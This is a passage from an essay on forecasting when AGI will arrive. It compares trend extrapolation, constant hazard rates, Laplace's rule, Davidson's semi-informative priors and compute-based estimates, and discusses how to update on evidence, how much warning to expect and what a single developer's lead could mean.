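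The medal was therefore not a jump in the difficulty of problems AI could solve, and someone tracking that difficulty could have predicted it. Before the contest, an Epoch AI article quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, though betting odds implied that gold was unlikely. But AlphaProof was built for mathematics, and OpenAI said its medal-winning model was a general language model working without tools. Greg Burnham, who followed AI's progress at mathematics closely, had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon. The models also had to be reliable, since each had only one chance to submit its answers. So the methods may have jumped in generality and reliability, which difficulty ratings can't measure.

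This only partly excuses the forecasters of 2022, who had no olympiad trend to go on but did have other signs. Forecasters' median date for an olympiad gold moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 in July 2022, then to 2028 and then to 2026. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, predicted in 2021 that by July 2025 the best model would score only 30% on MATH, a much easier test. In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters, taken as a group, did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, although the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the 38 questions were about things that change slowly.

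Revenue is a clearer case of a trend that really did bend. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling from the right starting point gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. In years of progress at that rate, the growth of 2025 was worth

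log(30.4 / 6.4) / log(3) ≈ 1.4 years

After one year, revenue was about five months ahead of even the optimistic trend, so a forecast error of nearly half corresponds to a very small jump. That jump looks like part of an acceleration, since Todd estimates that revenue grew even faster in early 2026. The Cybench error came partly from forecasters' assumptions. Epoch AI found that some forecasters had reasoned from how hard the test seemed instead of extending its past scores, and that others expected companies to keep high hacking scores quiet.

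### Predictions that need work and predictions that need an insight

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected decades of AI predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), distinguished goals that need only sustained work from goals that need an insight. They judged predictions about work to be much more reliable, because people have finished similar projects before and know roughly how long they took, and because luck averages out over many small improvements. There is no such record for insights. They argued from examples and did not compare error rates, but the table fits their view fairly well. The forecasts for FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Verified, which concerned another year of work on existing models, were close.

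Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis. They thought the arrival of AGI might be even harder to predict, because mathematicians at least knew what they were trying to prove. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected it to take 27 years before AI could solve a problem of that kind. This is suspiciously close to the "25 years or so" that people tend to predict for AI whenever they are asked, as Müller and Bostrom (2016) noted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*.

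If AGI needs a missing idea, it may become easier to estimate when AGI will arrive as AI does more of the search for that idea, because people can partly measure how good AI is at research.

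## How to forecast when progress might jump

Forecasters who expect gradual progress can measure how far AI still has to go and how fast it is moving, but those who expect a jump once a hard problem is solved can only estimate the chance that someone solves it in a given year. The two forecasts change very differently as time passes, and anyone unsure which view is right needs both.

### Extending a curve

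The gradual forecast is a simple division:

years until the threshold = (threshold − present score) / yearly gain

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 166 in September 2026 and had been rising by about 14 points a year. Nobody knows what an AGI would score, so the table uses two hypothetical thresholds.

| Yearly gain | Years until a score of 200 | Years until a score of 300 |
|---|---|---|
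| 12 points | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| 14 points | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 16 points | 2.1 | 8.4 |

Misjudging the pace by two points a year moves the nearer date by four or five months and the farther one by more than a year. Misjudging the threshold moves the date by a year for every 14 points. The error in pace can be larger than two points, since the index rose by only 6 points a year until September 2024. At that pace, a score of 300 would be 22 years away.

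Forecasts also depend on the shape of the curve. METR's time horizon for the best models has reached about a working week and doubles every 3.6 months. A working year is about 50 times as long, so at a steady rate the models would reach it in 20 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, they would reach it in 16 months. The two curves differ by only four months at that point, but on the second the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when AI will outdo people at programming, and an appendix examines how much the estimate depends on this kind of steepening. Lifland revised the forecasting model in May 2025 after feedback, which made his forecast moderately later.

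### A constant chance each year

Under the missing-piece view, the forecaster needs a hazard rate, the chance per year that the discovery happens if it has not happened yet. If the rate stays at h, then

chance of success within t years = 1 − e^(−ht)

At 4% a year, the chance is 33% within 10 years and 55% within 20. The average wait is 1/h, or 25 years, and after a decade of failure the average remaining wait is still 25 years. A rate of 2% a year lowers the 10-year chance to 18%, and a rate of 8% raises it to 55%.

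The yearly chance of AGI may change over time. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, the blogger TsviBT (2023) quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that it is unusually high now because the inputs to AI research are growing so fast. TsviBT accepts the logic but doubts that all the necessary inputs are growing, because many new researchers work on scaling up and applying existing ideas, and adding people does little to speed up thinking when each step depends on the last.

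AI could increase the rate of breakthroughs by helping to search for them. If a rate of 4% a year grew by a fifth every year, the chance of a breakthrough within ten years would be 68% instead of 33%. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Toby Ord said that how likely AI is to drive its own improvement depends largely on the kind of progress needed. He thought current models might manage a long series of small improvements, but had not yet shown that they could produce rare creative ideas such as connectionism, the idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units. The famous proofs of late 2026 make his doubt less persuasive, although a mathematician can check whether a proof has reached its goal far more easily than a researcher can recognize the start of a better learning method.

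### Getting a rate from past failures

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all one knows is how often it has risen before. His rule of succession begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, it gives

chance of success on the next try = 1 / (n + 2)

The usual starting date for AI research is 1956, the year of a workshop at Dartmouth College. Seventy years without AGI give a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, of AGI in the next year and a 12% chance in the next ten. This estimate falls with each year that passes without AGI, unlike a fixed hazard rate, and would be about half as high after another 70 years.

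The forecast from Laplace's rule depends on what counts as one try. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If the decade is one try, the rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If each year is a try, the chance is 48%. To avoid the choice, Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that is the same as Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander used for new AI methods. After 70 years without AGI, the formula gives a 12.5% chance of AGI in the next ten. They warn that this kind of estimate is still too high when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record of failure is short.

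Tom Davidson found a worse problem with using Laplace's rule for AGI. The researchers at Dartmouth would have had to believe that they had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, therefore lets the forecaster choose a lower chance for the first year, 1/N. In the simplest version, after n years of failure,

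chance of success in the next year = 1 / (N + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. The table uses Davidson's formula to work out the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026. Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought with symbols around 1650, and computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable around 2000.

| Chance of success in the first year | Counting from 1650 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
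|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 2.6% | 12% | 27% |
| 1 in 50 | 2.3% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With Laplace's starting chance, moving the start date changes the forecast tenfold. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the start date matters much less, but only because past failure also matters less. Seventy years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's initial guess.

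Davidson based that guess on several groups of comparable cases. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved took a median of 75 years, which suggested a first-year chance between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50. Records of how long mathematical conjectures stay open suggested about 1 in 170. The rarity of inventions that transform all work suggested less than 1 in 130. He considered all these arguments fairly weak and chose 1 in 300 as his central figure. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) warns that the choice of comparison group greatly affects the result.

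One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* calls the whole approach useless because AI research never had a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson's report partly answers this objection, since a forecaster can instead start with a longer period, for example by assuming a 10% chance of success in the first 20 years, but that 10% is still hard to justify.

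*Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) argues against giving AGI a 10% chance per decade simply because nobody knows when it will arrive. The same reasoning would give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, nuclear catastrophe and the collapse of the financial system. If 20 independent events each had that chance, at least one would happen in 88% of decades. Davidson made a similar check by counting the transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020, and took the result as a reason to keep the first-year chance of AGI below 1 in 100.

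Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with plausible assumptions giving anything from 1% to 18%. Counting calendar years gave 4%, counting researchers' working time gave 8%, and counting compute gave 15%. The last two were higher because researcher time and compute were growing quickly, so each year counted as more attempts. Davidson deliberately left how capable AI has become out of all these estimates, to find out what one should believe before looking at that evidence. By late 2026 it is most of the relevant evidence, so his method is best used as a starting point.

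### When several ideas are missing

Gradual progress and a missing piece can be two ends of one scale. Suppose that AGI needs k ideas, that researchers must find them one after another, and that each has the same constant chance per year of being found. As in Christiano's argument about many small ideas, luck averages out, so the arrival date becomes more predictable as k rises:

typical error / average wait = 1/√k

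The typical error here is one standard deviation. In the table, the average total wait is always 25 years.

| Ideas needed | Average wait for each | Typical error | Chance of AGI within 10 years | Chance that it arrives between years 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 years | 25 years (100%) | 33% | 15% |
| 4 | 6.25 years | 12.5 years (50%) | 8% | 31% |
| 25 | 1 year | 5 years (20%) | Less than 0.01% | 69% |

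If a field needs 25 ideas of about equal difficulty and finds about one a year, its record looks like a trend. If one of the ideas instead takes up half of the average total wait, the typical forecasting error rises from 20% to 51%, about the same as for a field that needs only four equally hard ideas.

The model is also less useful if nobody knows how many ideas remain. Davidson simulated a search in which several steps had to be completed in order and the forecaster knew only that the last one was unfinished. The yearly chance of success began very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. After about 50 years it was within a factor of two of the chance in his simple model. So a forecaster who cannot count the missing ideas ends up close to a plain hazard rate, even if many ideas are missing.

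Epoch AI's review of AI forecasts describes a published model based on counting discoveries. It lists those made since 1945 that were at least as important as the LSTM, assumes that they will keep coming at the same pace, and relies on a guess about what fraction of the necessary ones researchers have already made. The model gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2050. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, they gave this one 3% of the total weight. The pace of discovery could fall if the easy discoveries came first, or rise as more people join the search.

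Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, seems to think only a few pieces of AGI are missing. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an interview from early 2025 in which he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. 程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that he used to say AGI was five to ten years away, and shortened this to three to five years in early 2026. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The midpoint of his range fell by 18 months in less than ten months. Someone using a fixed hazard rate would not have changed the expected wait, so he appears to be responding to progress he can see.

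### Combining the two views and updating them

A forecaster who is unsure which view is right should average probabilities rather than dates. Suppose someone gives 70% to gradual progress, with AGI arriving in 12 years, give or take four, and 30% to AGI depending on a single missing piece that has a 4% chance of being found each year. The combined chance of AGI is about 5% within five years and 87% within twenty. All of the five-year chance comes from the missing-piece view. Averaging the two expected dates with the same weights would give 16 years and hide that chance.

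When several forecasts are averaged, the weights matter as much as the forecasts themselves. The five models in Epoch AI's review put the chance of transformative AI by 2050 at 8% to 47%, and the average using the staff's weights was 27%.

Evidence should change the weights. Take the same starting point of 70% and 30%, and suppose that ten years pass without any visible approach to AGI. Someone who expects gradual progress might have given this a probability of 0.3. Under the missing-piece view, with a 4% hazard rate, the probability is 0.67, the chance that nobody has found the idea yet. The new probability of the missing-piece view is

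(0.30 × 0.67) / (0.30 × 0.67 + 0.70 × 0.30) ≈ 0.49

The table adds the other things that could happen in those ten years, again with invented probabilities.

| What happens in ten years | Probability if progress is gradual | Probability if a piece is missing | Belief in a missing piece afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible approach to AGI | 0.30 | 0.67 | 49% |
| A steady, visible approach | 0.70 | 0.10 | 6% |
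| AGI arrives without warning | 0 | 0.23 | 100% |

Steady progress is stronger evidence than stagnation, because stagnation is fairly likely under both the gradual and the sudden view. *Thoughts on short timelines* used similar reasoning in late 2018. It argued that if AGI were near, ground-breaking results should be coming all the time. It found nothing comparable since AlphaGo's match in March 2016, so it put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1 to 2%. The same test now favors the view that AGI is near.

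How much new evidence should change belief in a missing piece depends on what the missing-piece view predicted. Byrnes, for example, would not count better language models as progress toward AGI. If ten years of rising scores on language-model tests had a 60% probability under his view, seeing them would lower belief in a missing piece only from 30% to 27%. To learn much from the next few years, people on both sides need to write down beforehand what they expect language models to be unable to do.

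### Starting from the difficulty of the task

A forecaster can also start from what a task requires instead of how well AI does it today. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation predicts the pace of progress fairly well on tasks AI can already do a little, but badly on tasks it cannot do at all. In 2012 Robin Hanson asked experts how far AI had moved toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years, and their answers implied that the rest would take a century or more. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions.

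For such tasks, Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that the resources it uses are enough. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30. Developers can already afford that much compute and, for most tasks, can collect as much data as a person sees. He infers that they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and physical limits imply that its search used fewer than 10^45 operations.

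He then treats every power of ten between the compute already spent and that limit as equally likely to be where the search succeeds. If developers have spent 10^30 operations, 15 powers of ten remain. He expected total spending to grow a thousandfold, or three powers of ten, by the end of the decade:

3 / 15 = 20%

He halves this to 10% to allow for mistakes in the model. He also thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

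Erdil's figure is in effect a hazard rate per tenfold increase in compute instead of per year. Unlike Laplace's rule, it has an upper limit, so failure makes success on the next stretch more likely. If three tenfold increases passed without success, the chance for the next three would be 3/12, or 25%. The limit is the weak point because it estimates how much computation evolution could have used, not how much the search needs. If 10^35 operations were certainly enough, the first calculation would give 60%.

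Erdil's method did well on one question. He expected jobs that need scientific skill to be vulnerable to automation by language models, because evolution had long refined the brain for seeing and moving but not for scientific reasoning. Some economists expected those jobs to resist automation, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 fit Erdil's prediction. He also expects many more sudden gains like the arrival of reasoning models, though on the Epoch index that gain equaled only about nine months of progress.

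### How much warning to expect

If progress is gradual, the warning time depends on how far a recognizable sign is from the event people are worried about and how fast AI is improving. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it is less than a year, 50% that it is less than four years and 75% that it is less than ten. By his estimate, a government that needs four years to prepare and doesn't start until the first stage would have an even chance of finishing too late.

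There might be no sign that a missing piece is about to be found, as the fire-alarm essay argued. Suppose that preparations take five years and the hazard rate is 4% a year. If work starts now, there is an 18% chance that the discovery comes before the preparations are finished. If everyone first waits ten years for a sign that never appears, that chance is 45%. Waiting can help because people prepare better when they know what the system looks like. But to know that, they must first see something similar, which is least likely if progress jumps.

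Preparing only for the next few years would also be a mistake. TsviBT wants people to work on plans that would help if AGI took 20 or 50 years, as well as plans for the next ten. Ord's 80% range for AI's transformative effects runs from 3 to 100 years, according to *Monday AI Radar 18*. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he recommends planning around that uncertainty instead of waiting for it to go away. He told Wiblin that work aimed at an early arrival has some advantages because it is more concrete and fewer people are doing it, but he still favors a balanced mix.

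Pretraining loss can give early warning of a jump because it can show that a base model is stronger before reinforcement learning turns it into a product. AI's effect on AI research also matters because it changes the speed of later progress. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hassabis saw only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents made engineers much more productive but systems did not yet improve on their own.

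If progress depends on a missing piece, it makes more sense to track the search for it than to estimate how far off it is. Useful signs would include how many people work on alternatives to language models, how quickly small versions of those alternatives learn, and whether AI can come up with original ideas. Hassabis has proposed testing for original ideas by training an AI only on scientific knowledge from before 1901 and seeing whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. A pass-or-fail result would give little warning of a jump, but recording how many hints the AI needed could show it getting closer.

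Public releases are a poor guide to the timing of a jump. Suppose a company's models improve by 14 points a year, and it normally releases each one three months after finishing it. It then releases nothing for a year, until it publishes its newest model on the day it is ready. The public record rises by 17.5 points overnight, although the company's rate of progress never changed. The new model is 15 months of work ahead of the last one, and 12 months have passed, so by AI Impacts' formula the jump is only three months. If a company instead solved a problem that had been holding back progress and kept the resulting model to itself, its internal scores would jump while the public record stayed flat. Only someone with inside access, like METR's at Anthropic, would get any warning.

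### One developer's lead

AI Impacts considers a large jump important mainly because two dangerous situations arguably require one. In the first, a single group gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the second, everything depends on how one system behaves when its developers first deploy it. If progress is gradual, rivals have systems that are almost as good, and people can learn from the mistakes of slightly weaker systems.

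At 14 points a year, a company three months ahead of its rivals leads by 3.5 points. If it alone found an idea worth ten years of progress, its lead would grow by 140 points. How long the larger lead lasted would depend more on how long the company could keep the idea secret than on the size of the jump, because rivals with similar data centers might need little more than the idea to catch up.

Gradual progress can also produce a dangerous lead if it is fast enough. If models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a company three months ahead has models that can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rivals' models can. If the horizon doubled every two weeks, the same three-month lead would let its models handle tasks 90 times as long.
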